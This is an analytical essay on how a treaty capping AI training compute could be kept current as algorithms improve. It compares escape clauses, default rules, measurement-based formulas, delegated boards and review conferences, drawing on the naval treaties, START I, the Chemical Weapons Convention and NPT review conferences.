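*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two identical countries that trade with each other. In every period, companies that want protection put an unpredictable amount of pressure on each government. The government can keep its tariffs low, raise them under an escape clause and pay a penalty, or abandon the agreement. If the penalty is small, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. If it is too large, they never use the clause, and the agreement collapses when the pressure becomes severe. With a penalty between these extremes, they use the clause occasionally,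 pay the penalty, and go back to cooperating.

Trade statistics are consistent with this. Governments used the main escape clause of the world trade rules, which entitled exporters harmed by its use to compensation or retaliation, only about 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used anti-dumping measures, which are cheaper and target goods sold at unfairly low prices, more than 2,000 times from 1970 on.

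An escape clause would be a bad way to let governments exceed a compute limit. When a country removes a temporary tariff, most of the harm stops, but a model trained above the limit still exists, and others can copy it. The governments in Rosendorff and Milner's model tolerate each other's exceptions because each expects to need one later. That tolerance would be too dangerous if a single training run could cause a catastrophe. Rosendorff and Milner note that escape clauses seem less prominent in arms control, and that the SALT agreements on nuclear weapons had none.

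A compute treaty could use the idea for smaller exceptions, such as letting a party delay a scheduled cut by six months if it gave up some of its chips during that time. It could also use the idea to tighten limits in an emergency. Any party could halt all large training runs for 60 days, but would have to compensate the others if they found its evidence unconvincing. Without that requirement, a government could halt its rivals' runs whenever it wanted.

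### What happens when nobody agrees

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their views, the fewer changes all of them will accept. If every change to the compute limit needs consensus, each government is a veto player, and any government that prefers the existing limit can keep it in place.

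Suppose three governments want limits of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and the current limit is 10^24. The third government already has what it wants. It can refuse every cut, or demand large concessions for accepting one.

In most fields, deadlock preserves the existing policy, but a fixed compute limit becomes looser in effect as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP to keep stopping the same models. A government that cared only about which models the treaty stopped would agree to that cut, but one that wanted a looser policy without saying so could dispute the measurements of progress.

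The outcome depends heavily on the default rule. Suppose the limit will fall to 10^21 FLOP unless all three governments agree on another number, and all three want a higher one. If each government judges a limit by how many factors of ten it is from its ideal, the first government, whose ideal is 10^22, will accept anything up to 10^23 to avoid 10^21. The third government can therefore get a limit as high as 10^23, even though no government's preferences have changed and each still has a veto.

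An automatic cut in the compute limit works only if every country the treaty needs would rather accept the lower limit than withdraw. Governments can leave, so if they fail to agree on a limit, there may be no treaty. Some governments would also foresee being held to the lower limit and refuse to sign.

A limit that expires unless the parties renew it has nearly the opposite effect. The government that cares least about having a limit can threaten to let it lapse, and the governments that fear AI most will concede the most to save it. Finke points out that developers confident the treaty would end could also spend its last years preparing for a burst of development. When a treaty lapses, a later agreement can usually repair the damage, but a few months without a compute limit might be enough for somebody to train a dangerous model.

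Finke nevertheless recommends a fixed term as part of a procedure for relaxing the limit. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions under which AI development could safely resume. If the parties couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. The deadline would give them a reason to agree, but a government that wanted the treaty to end could use it by refusing.

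A small change in wording can make a fixed-term treaty continue, rather than expire, if governments do nothing. *Networked Nonproliferation* recounts that during the talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Italy proposed that the treaty run for a fixed number of years and then renew automatically for the same period, except for states that gave six months' notice that they were leaving.

The best default is probably for the compute limit to fall, to offset drift, unless the parties agree to hold or raise it. Governments that expect to want a higher limit later would need something in return for accepting this default, such as a guaranteed vote every few years on relaxing the limit.

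### Tying the limit to a measurement

A treaty could commit governments at the start to a formula for calculating the compute limit, instead of to numbers chosen in advance. Kydland and Prescott mention in a footnote that a plan can allow for uncertainty by making its decisions depend on later observations.

For example, let C₀ be the computation that the best permitted methods need to pass a fixed set of tests on the day of signing, and C the computation they need now. The limit would be

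L = 10^24 × C/C₀

If C₀ is 5 × 10^21 FLOP and new methods cut C to 10^21, the limit falls to 2 × 10^23 without anyone having to forecast progress or agree to the lower limit.

The formula should use the computation needed today, as this one does, and not an estimated yearly rate of progress, because errors in the rate compound. Suppose the true rate is sixfold a year and the treaty's staff estimate threefold. If they apply their estimate every year, the limit is twice as high as it should be after one year, four times after two and 32 times after five. If they instead measure C afresh each year and are always off by a factor of two, the limit stays off by a factor of two.

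A formula would still be subject to the other difficulties of measuring progress, such as tests that have become too easy and methods that are kept secret. An anomalous result could also cause a very large cut, so the treaty should cap how far the limit can move in a year without a human decision.

Relaxing the limit by formula is much harder, because nobody has a good measure of safety. Finke considers several possible conditions, including a period without AI-related incidents, a model that paid testers cannot trick into producing harmful output, and a mathematical proof that a system is safe. In general, the easier a condition is to check, the less accurately it captures the risk. Companies would also work hard to meet the condition whether or not this made their models safer. A treaty might therefore tighten the limit by formula but require a decision to relax it.

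If a formula sets the limit, somebody has to take the measurements. Koremenos and colleagues observe that governments can let a central body collect information without giving it control over their decisions. With a formula, the two are harder to separate, because whoever chooses the tests can change the limit.

### Letting somebody else decide

Governments could go further and let a technical board set the limit. Political scientists usually analyse such delegation as a relationship between a principal, who grants authority, and an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), edited by Darren Hawkins and colleagues, applies this approach to international bodies.

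Governments can delegate to an agent to commit themselves to a policy, as well as to gain speed and expertise. Governments that know they will be tempted to raise inflation before an election can let an independent central bank set interest rates, and many have done so. Economists have also proposed appointing central bankers who dislike inflation more than the public does, to offset the temptation. Parties to a compute limit could likewise appoint board members known to be more cautious than the parties themselves.

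The drawback of delegation is that an agent may pursue its own aims. Board members might become too close to the companies they regulate, or too attached to their own authority. Governments can guard against this by giving the board a narrow mandate, choosing its members carefully, requiring reports and keeping the power to overrule it. But each safeguard makes the board slower or less independent, which defeats some of the purpose of delegating.

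How much a board can change the limit depends most on who can overrule it. In the earlier example, three governments want limits of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and the current limit is 10^24. If any one of them can cancel the board's decision, the board can do only what all three accept, so delegation achieves very little. If all three must agree to cancel, the board can choose any number between 10^22 and 10^24, because at least one government will always prefer the board's number to the current limit. If any two can replace the board's number with their own, the board can't set a limit far from 10^23, the number the middle government wants.

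*Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2008), by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, examines arrangements like a board that can bind a government against its wishes. A government that has consented to the board's procedure hasn't agreed to any particular limit, and the first limit it strongly opposes will test whether it stands by that consent.

Governments don't often delegate authority to international agencies. According to Koremenos and colleagues, governments worry that the agencies will waste money and, above all, expand their own powers. But when renegotiation becomes too burdensome, governments may set up a body that can adjust the terms. Members of the European Union have accepted majority voting, which can bind a government to a decision it voted against. Koremenos and colleagues also expect the states that contribute most to an institution to demand the most control over it,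 as the permanent members of the UN Security Council did. The United States and China would very likely want vetoes over a compute board. If they got them, the board could act quickly only when the two agreed.

A compute board also differs from a central bank in that its mistakes may be harder to notice. If a central bank makes a mistake, inflation visibly rises, and the bank or the government can correct it later. If a compute board sets the limit too high, perhaps nobody notices until someone has trained a dangerous model. Governments can't rely on judging the board by its results, so they would have to watch its reasoning and measurements closely from the start.

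### How far off each procedure gets

The following figures are illustrative, not a forecast. Assume that the parties want to prohibit the same capabilities throughout, that 10^24 FLOP is the right limit on the day of signing, that everyone can measure progress perfectly and that nobody cheats. If algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for a given capability by g each year, the right limit after t years is 10^24/g^t FLOP.

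The schedule in this example assumes threefold progress a year, so its limit falls smoothly by a factor of three each year and reaches 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. If progress is actually sixfold, the right limit is 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the scheduled limit is four times too high. If progress is only 1.5-fold, the right limit is 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the scheduled limit is four times too low. If the limit were cut once a year instead of smoothly, it would be up to three times higher than the smooth schedule just before each cut.

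An annual conference sets the right limit for the day it meets. By the next conference, a year later, that limit is out of date by a factor of g. If governments then need a year to ratify each decision, the factor becomes g². The board resets the limit every 30 days, so the factor is g^(30/365), or about 1.16 at sixfold annual progress. The last row of the table shows a board that wants a limit twice as high as the one the parties want.

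| Procedure | Progress 1.5-fold a year | Progress threefold a year | Progress sixfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit never changes | 2.25 times too high | 9 times too high | 36 times too high |
| Schedule that assumes threefold progress | 4 times too low | correct | 4 times too high |
| Annual conference, immediate effect | up to 1.5 times too high | up to 3 times too high | up to 6 times too high |
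| Annual conference, a year to ratify | up to 2.25 times too high | up to 9 times too high | up to 36 times too high |
| Board that acts within 30 days | up to 1.03 times too high | up to 1.09 times too high | up to 1.16 times too high |
| The same board, aiming twice as high | up to 2.1 times too high | up to 2.2 times too high | up to 2.3 times too high |

These figures are for the end of the second year. At that point, a conference whose decisions take a year to ratify has not yet lowered the limit, because its first cut is only about to take effect. In later years the conference does better than leaving the limit unchanged. If progress is sixfold a year, an unchanged limit is 216 times too high after three years, while the conference's limit is 36 times too high.

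The schedule's error grows for as long as the forecast is wrong. If progress is sixfold a year, the error doubles annually and exceeds the worst error of an annual conference after about two and a half years. If the conference's decisions take a year to ratify, this takes just over five years.

A conference could also forecast progress. The error reaches a factor of 36 because the conference chooses the right limit for the day it meets, but the limit applies one to two years later. If it instead adopted a limit that fell by a factor of three each year from the day of the meeting, the largest error under sixfold annual progress would be a factor of four. A series of short schedules, each starting from new measurements, has most of the advantages of a long schedule, and its errors have much less time to grow.

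Slow measurements reduce the board's advantage but don't remove it. If the staff need three months to measure progress, the worst error at sixfold progress rises from 1.16 to about 1.8 for the board, and from 6 to about 9 for a conference whose decisions take effect immediately. A schedule doesn't use new measurements, so the delay doesn't affect it.

These figures leave out the chance that governments fail to act. At sixfold progress, one failed conference turns an error of 6 into an error of 36. A schedule is safer in this respect because it continues unless governments agree to stop it. For the same reason, it will also keep cutting a limit that is already too low, and governments might well tolerate a limit that is too low for less time than one that is too high.

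A fixed schedule works best when governments are more likely to abandon their commitments than the forecast behind the schedule is to be badly wrong. This is most plausible in the first few years, before forecasting errors have compounded. A schedule is also a reasonable choice when two rival governments don't trust any board, since they can check a date and a number for themselves.

Renegotiation works best when progress is slow, when few parties have to agree and when they disagree about aims. If progress is 1.5-fold a year, an annual conference whose decisions take effect immediately keeps the limit within a factor of 1.5 of what the parties want. That is better than a fast board that wants a limit twice as high as the parties do. Renegotiation also suits relaxing the limit, because governments have to judge how much risk to accept and can more safely wait than when tightening it.

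A board does best when progress is fast and the parties broadly agree on what they want to prevent. At sixfold progress, a board could aim for a limit five times higher than the parties want and still do slightly better than an annual conference at the conference's worst moment. At 1.5-fold progress, it could aim only about 1.45 times higher before it lost that advantage. The case for a board therefore depends mainly on fast progress, and governments would have much less reason to accept a board if a ban on AI research slowed progress.

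## Treaty records: schedules fixed in advance

A schedule helps only if governments keep to it for years after signing, and their record is mixed. The United States and Russia finished the nuclear cuts in the START I treaty on time. The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapons eleven years after the latest date the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are probably the most useful precedent for a compute limit, because they restricted a technology that was still improving and contained clauses for changing the limits.

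### Battleships

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. They wanted to end a race to build capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the core of every large navy. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited individual ships and fleets. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry a gun wider than 16 inches. Replacement fleets could total 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

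The treaty also set a timetable for scrapping and replacing ships. It named the ships each navy could keep, and the United States, Britain and Japan had to disable their other capital ships within six months of the treaty's entry into force and finish scrapping them within eighteen. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building a capital ship until November 1931. After that, navies could generally replace a ship only when it was twenty years old, according to a table for each country.

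Article XXI let any party call a conference if it thought a change of circumstances had affected its security. It also required the United States to arrange a conference on "possible technical and scientific developments" once the treaty had been in force for eight years, in August 1931. Any amendment needed the agreement of all five governments.

Before then, at a conference in London in 1930, they extended the pause in building to the end of 1936, and the three largest naval powers agreed to dispose of nine more capital ships. They also broadened the definition of an aircraft carrier, which had covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons and so had left smaller carriers outside the limit on total carrier tonnage.

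The Washington treaty left a bigger gap for cruisers. It limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build, and navies began competing to build cruisers of exactly that size. Eight years later, the London treaty capped the total for the three largest navies. Developers under a limit on training might similarly put their effort into inference.

Navies mostly kept to the timetable for capital ships, although Finke notes that several parties broke the treaty in spirit or outright. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so each government could be fairly sure the others were complying. The pause also saved everyone a lot of money.

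### The escalator clauses

France and Italy couldn't settle their rivalry in the Mediterranean and stayed out of the 1930 limits on smaller warships. Britain, the United States and Japan therefore added an "escalator clause", Article 21 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (reproduced by the naval history site NavWeaps). It let a party raise its own tonnage if it felt threatened by new ships built by a country outside the limits. That party had to tell the other two how large an increase it needed and why, but it didn't need their consent. They could then make a proportionate increase.

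Britain used the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), an editorial in the New Zealand Herald, reported that Britain was worried about increases in other European navies, including more than 70 submarines under construction or planned. It described how Britain's response to a problem in the Mediterranean added to the fleets in the Pacific within two months, as the United States announced that it would keep the same extra tonnage and Japan said that it would keep surplus destroyers and submarines to match.

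A second London treaty, signed in March 1936, limited guns on new capital ships to 14 inches, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. But if any of the five Washington powers failed to accept this limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest, it would rise to 16 inches. Two of those powers, Japan and Italy, hadn't signed the treaty, so the drafters had good reason to plan for a refusal.

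By January 1937 Japan was the only major naval power that hadn't accepted a 14-inch limit on battleship guns, according to a telegram from the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*). The British Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that Japan had declined on 27 March (Hansard, 1937). The limit became 16 inches without further negotiation. In June the United States made a last attempt to keep the lower limit by asking the other four powers to observe it voluntarily (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*), but it later built its new battleships with 16-inch guns.

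Britain had already begun two battleships with 14-inch guns. By complying early, it got weaker ships than the government that waited and could still choose. A conditional compute limit could similarly disadvantage a company that planned for the lower number if the condition failed. A treaty could avoid some of this by settling the condition well before anyone has to commit money.

The 1936 treaty also had an escalator clause, Article 25. If a country outside the treaty built or authorised a ship above the limits, any party could give notice that it wanted to exceed them too. The parties would then consult, and after three months each could go as far beyond the limits as it thought its security required.

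This clause depended on knowing what outsiders were building. In March 1937 a newspaper report reprinted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *United States* (1937) mentioned rumours that Japan planned one or two battleships of 45,000 tons with 18-inch guns. A year later, Japan was still refusing to give any information. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938) admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship above the limits. He wanted to use the clause anyway, arguing that Japan's secrecy itself affected American security.

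Hull also wanted no new upper limit. After three months of talks, the United States, Britain and France raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower figure but that this was the lowest the three could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Without an agreement, each could have built whatever it liked, so the government that cared least about a limit had the strongest bargaining position.

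The suspicions about Japan were correct. It had begun building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, with 18-inch guns and a displacement of about 64,000 tons, far above even the new limit.

Three months is fast for a treaty change, and the new limit took effect on the day of signature. If algorithmic progress were sixfold a year, a compute limit would go out of date by a factor of only about 1.6 during talks of that length. But the governments in 1938 were allowing themselves to build bigger ships. The 1936 treaty's only provision for lowering the limits was a consultation in late 1940 about whether smaller ships or guns might be possible, and war broke out before then.

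### Why Japan left

Under Article XXIII, the Washington treaty would last until at least 31 December 1936, and any party could end it for everyone with two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest possible date. The guaranteed term therefore had some value, but Japan ended the treaty as soon as the terms allowed.

Norman Davis told American senators in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that Japan had denounced the treaty because it was too rigid. Davis had led the American delegation in London and was asking the senators to approve a more flexible replacement, so he had a reason to blame rigidity. The Japanese ambassador, Hirosi Saito, gave a more specific explanation in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. His government wanted to end the ratio system, which allowed Japan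 only three fifths of the American or British tonnage in capital ships.

At the London conference, Japan proposed the same upper limit for every navy and walked out when the other powers refused. Davis argued that equal navies would have made Japan superior, because the countries had different needs and vulnerabilities. More flexible rules about guns wouldn't have settled this disagreement.

A uniform compute limit sets no ratio between countries, which should make it easier for a weaker country to accept. That country might still think the limit preserves the leader's advantage in chips and existing models. Japan rejected the 14-inch gun limit on similar grounds. Hull (1937) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* that Japan opposed limiting the type of ship without also limiting the number. A government with fewer data centres might likewise refuse a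 cap on each training run unless the treaty also capped every country's total stock of chips.

### Nuclear weapons in three steps

Finke writes that START I is perhaps the closest precedent for a treaty limiting AI. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. It set deadlines for the cuts at three, five and seven years after the treaty entered into force.

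| Deadline | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads, by the treaty's counting rules | Warheads on ballistic missiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 1997 | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
| December 1999 | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| December 2001 | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

The United States and Russia were both below the final limits on 5 December 2001, according to the State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001). Russia declared 1,136 missiles and bombers and 5,518 warheads in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, although it still had questions about other treaty obligations. Bleek's *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions* says the two countries cut their total strategic arsenals by more than 40 per cent over the decade. They exchanged information regularly and inspected each other's sites throughout. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* says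 they kept to the limits for another eight years.

START I has the best record of any schedule here, but it may have been easy to keep. Russia ended up 29 per cent below the limit on missiles and bombers. The Cold War was over, many of Russia's missiles were ageing, and it had little money to replace them. The think tank NTI says that the numerical limits "quickly became outdated", while the inspections and exchanges of information stayed valuable to the end. If the schedule required roughly what governments wanted to do anyway, its record is little evidence of whether they would keep to a harder one.

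The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) reports that Russia and the United States also met the seven-year deadline in New START, the 2010 treaty that later replaced START I. By then they had been inspecting each other's arsenals for many years, but a new AI treaty would have no such history.

START I also shows why a schedule's starting date matters. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing, and the treaty didn't enter into force until December 1994, after Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had all joined. Its deadlines ran from entry into force, so they were all delayed too. The delay of three years and four months did limited harm to a treaty about warheads. The same delay in a compute treaty would leave the initial limit about 40 times too high before the first scheduled cut if annual progress were threefold, and about 400 times too high if it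 were sixfold. A compute schedule should therefore use calendar dates or count from the day of signing.

### Deadlines for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires countries to destroy their stocks. For the most dangerous category, they had to destroy 1 per cent within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and everything within ten, by April 2007. A country struggling to meet a deadline could ask the other parties for more time, but the treaty ruled out extending the final deadline beyond April 2012.

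Russia had the largest stockpile, about 40,000 tonnes, and missed the first target because it hadn't built the plants to destroy it. The United States, with about 28,000 tonnes, met the early targets but then fell behind. People living near some of the depots opposed burning the weapons, and Congress required the army to look for other methods. Both countries received extensions to April 2012, the last permitted date, and both missed it. By then the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stock and Russia about 62 per cent. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than sixteen years after the original deadline.

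In December 2011 the other parties voted by 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the late countries finish as soon as possible under closer reporting, rather than treat the delay as a serious breach. Neither country left the convention, and both eventually destroyed everything they had declared. The schedule was a credible commitment to complete destruction, but its dates were much less credible. The convention's absolute deadline made little difference once its two most powerful members were going to miss it.

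This leniency was sensible because the remaining weapons sat in known depots, inspectors monitored them, and they weren't becoming more dangerous. A five-year extension for a compute limit would be riskier, because at threefold annual progress the limit would be 243 times too high by the end.

On the other hand, obeying a lower compute limit doesn't require anybody to build a destruction plant. Developers only have to not start runs above the new limit, which they could do from the day it takes effect. The treaty's other obligations could face similar delays to those seen here, especially if governments had to move thousands of chips into monitored facilities. A treaty should probably schedule those obligations separately from cuts in the limit, so that a late building project doesn't become a reason to postpone a cut.

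### A number that never changed

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests of more than 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The ban was to start in March 1976. The treaty had no schedule for changing the limit and gave no body the power to revise it. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, although both said they would observe the limit in the meantime.

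The two governments spent years arguing about measurement. The United States accused the Soviet Union of testing above the limit, and scientists disagreed about whether the seismic readings supported the accusation. Eventually the governments negotiated much stronger verification rules but kept the 150-kiloton limit. They had no urgent need to change it, because a 150-kiloton explosion released the same energy in 1990 as in 1974.

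Even so, warhead designers learned to do more within the limit. The United States introduced the W88 warhead in the late 1980s, with an estimated yield of around 450 kilotons, three times the largest yield it was allowed to test. Its designers had to rely on lower-yield tests and calculation. This resembles algorithmic progress under a compute limit, but it was far slower and mattered less, because both countries already had much larger bombs. Even if algorithms improved only 1.57-fold a year, near the bottom of the published estimates, a compute limit left unchanged for sixteen years would end up more than a thousand times too high.

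### How far the comparison holds

The most obvious difference from AI is that a compute limit would have to change much faster. The powers raised the battleship limit by 29 per cent after sixteen years. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, a compute limit would have to fall by the same factor about every twelve weeks. START I's warhead limits fell by about a third over the four years between its first and last deadlines. A compute limit that kept pace with threefold annual progress would fall by a factor of 81 in the same time.

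Cutting warheads left the United States with fewer warheads, but if a compute limit falls at exactly the rate of algorithmic progress, developers can still build models as capable as before. Scheduled cuts to the compute limit might therefore be easier to accept than disarmament, provided that governments believe the estimate of progress.

Most of these schedules only required reductions, so they offer less evidence about relaxing a limit. One exception is the 1930 London treaty, which let the United States start its sixteenth, seventeenth and eighteenth heavy cruisers no earlier than 1933, 1934 and 1935. Those dates allowed a known number of ships of a known kind. Promising a date for allowing more capable AI would be much riskier, because negotiators would have to assume that safety research would succeed by then.

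Defenders of a schedule can reply that it could include alternative limits and a rule for choosing between them. The 1936 gun clause worked quickly because governments had already agreed on both possible limits, and because everyone could see whether Japan had accepted by the deadline. A compute treaty could work the same way. Suppose the limit normally falls by a factor of three a year, but by a factor of six after any year in which the computation needed to pass a fixed set of tests falls more than fourfold. If that computation actually falls sixfold every year, the limit will be twice as high as it should be after one year. It will stay twice as high as long as the measurements are right, whereas under a schedule that always cut the limit threefold, the error would double every year.

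That is a large improvement for one extra sentence in a treaty. A conditional clause would work less well if the condition depended on something hidden, like the size of Japan's battleships, and a secret laboratory's methods would be at least as hard to discover. The naval clauses let governments build more, which they were happy to do. But an automatic cut would require governments to accept a lower compute limit when AI was advancing unexpectedly fast, and none of these treaties tested whether they would.

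Drafters also cannot write conditions for developments they have not thought of. The Washington treaty limited aircraft carriers, but Article VIII classed the existing ones as "experimental", and most of the negotiators' effort went into battleships. Within twenty years carriers had become more important than battleships. If AI developers found a route to dangerous capabilities that needed little training computation, training computation would be the wrong quantity to limit, even with a very well designed schedule.

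## Treaty records: renegotiation and review conferences

Governments that renegotiate a limit can take account of developments they didn't foresee when they signed. But they have to agree on the change, and recently they mostly have not. The last three conferences to review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed text. A 1999 update to the main treaty on conventional weapons in Europe never took effect, and the last limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Some renegotiations have succeeded, the fastest in eight days.

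### How a review conference works

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars all but five of its parties from having nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The 191 parties meet about every five years to review whether everyone is keeping these promises and to agree on what to do next.

A committee starts preparing for each NPT review conference three years ahead. The next conference is due in New York in 2031, with preparatory meetings in 2028, 2029 and 2030 (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). These meetings often end in disagreement too. Kimball (2025), in *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*, reported that the last preparatory meeting before the 2026 conference came close to agreeing on a better review process, but that disputes among nuclear states prevented a deal.

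An NPT review conference lasts about four weeks. Its president writes a draft, the delegations argue over it, and the president writes another. The final document needs unanimous approval, as Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes.

A document adopted unanimously at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) records how the parties understand their obligations and what they intend to do, but it doesn't amend the treaty. An amendment needs approval from a majority of all parties, including the five nuclear powers and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A majority that includes those same governments must then ratify the amendment, and it binds only the parties that do. The parties have never amended the treaty. If an AI treaty used a similar procedure, governments might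 need a successful conference to agree that the compute limit was wrong, and then years to ratify a new one.

Every government has a veto, so much of the diplomacy is about who takes the blame for using it. According to Elbahtimy, who followed the 2026 conference in New York, the president's main way to apply pressure is to put a draft to the conference on the last day, so that any government that objects has to block it in front of the others. This only works on governments that mind being seen to object.

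### The Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1995

The most successful NPT conference was in 1995. The treaty's first 25 years had run out, and Article X required the parties to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority could decide, and no state had to ratify the decision.

More than a hundred governments sponsored a resolution for indefinite extension. Its opponents knew they would lose a vote, so they let the conference adopt the extension without one on 11 May. The conference also adopted promises to conclude a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 and to work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

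In 1995, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent and received promises in return. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it still isn't in force, and the Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction doesn't exist. A country that accepted a permanent compute limit in return for a promise to relax it later would run a similar risk of the promise not being kept.

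The NPT review conferences of 2000 and 2010 agreed on final documents, while those of 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026 did not. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) explain in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that in 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

The 2026 conference ended on 22 May. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had cut his draft from 13 pages to eight to try to reach agreement, removing several paragraphs, including one on North Korea's nuclear programme. One disputed passage said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet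 decided not to put the draft forward, so neither government had to block it publicly.

Observers disagree about the underlying cause. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the last three failures resulted from a single regional issue, and argues that review conferences shouldn't focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the Iran war, along with the nuclear powers' resistance to serious talks about disarmament. Good evidence supports the second explanation. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, while quarrelling about one another's arsenals, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. Elbahtimy found that, by the end, many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the text passed.

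If Goodman is right, a compute conference might do better if it discussed only the compute limit. That restriction would be hard to enforce under a consensus rule, and the United States and China have many other disputes they could raise.

Changing the date of an NPT review conference also requires consensus. The Netherlands and several other countries proposed bringing the next one forward to 2030, but Elbahtimy says the proposal found little support. Parties to a compute treaty would want to meet much more often than every five years, and they should probably write more frequent meetings into the treaty at the start.

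How much damage these failures did is also in dispute. Experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) say the NPT remains in force, but with less legitimacy. Some diplomats and analysts had argued beforehand that the treaty works perfectly well without a final document. Elbahtimy calls this "self-soothing", because a treaty also depends on political authority. Such failures would damage a compute treaty more directly, because a limit that nobody revises loosens every year.

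### Biological and autonomous weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In January 1995 its parties began negotiating a protocol under which countries would declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that visits wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and biodefence programmes. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, the American rejection ended the protocol.

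On the last day of the review conference that followed, in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference's president suspended the meeting for a year to keep it from failing outright. Inspections of training runs would raise similar fears about trade secrets. Governments would be unwise to sign a compute treaty first and leave inspections to a later protocol.

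In 2022 the parties created a new working group on verification and other subjects. It is supposed to report before the next review conference, which is due by the end of 2027. In December 2024 the group couldn't agree even on a package centred on scientific advice and technical assistance. The convention still has no verification system. The convention's future depends on whether governments can match the pace of biological innovation, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

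Talks on weapons that use AI have also been slow. In November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave experts two years to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that this followed more than ten years of discussion. A month before the conference, 163 states had backed a call in a United Nations committee to negotiate on such weapons, but the conference couldn't agree on a mandate for a binding treaty. The experts will also recommend whether the rules should be binding.

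### Tanks and artillery in Europe

In November 1990, the 22 members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It set the same limits for both alliances on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved by July 1991, and the Soviet Union by the end of that year.

The parties made a small correction first. In September 1993 Russia asked for looser limits on its forces near its northern and southern borders, and it exceeded those limits when they took full effect in November 1995. In May 1996 the parties redrew the map so that the limits covered a smaller area. They applied the change provisionally from the day they agreed on it, and it formally entered into force in May 1997. The correction kept Russia in the treaty, partly by legalizing forces that had breached the limits.

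Talks on a full adaptation opened in January 1997. On 19 November 1999, in Istanbul, 30 countries signed a new version with separate limits for each country, and all 30 had to ratify it. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it, but Ukraine never deposited the document needed to complete the process.

The NATO members refused to ratify until Russia kept the promises it had also made in Istanbul to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia withdrew most of its forces from Georgia but kept troops in Moldova, and it denied that these promises had any legal connection with the treaty.

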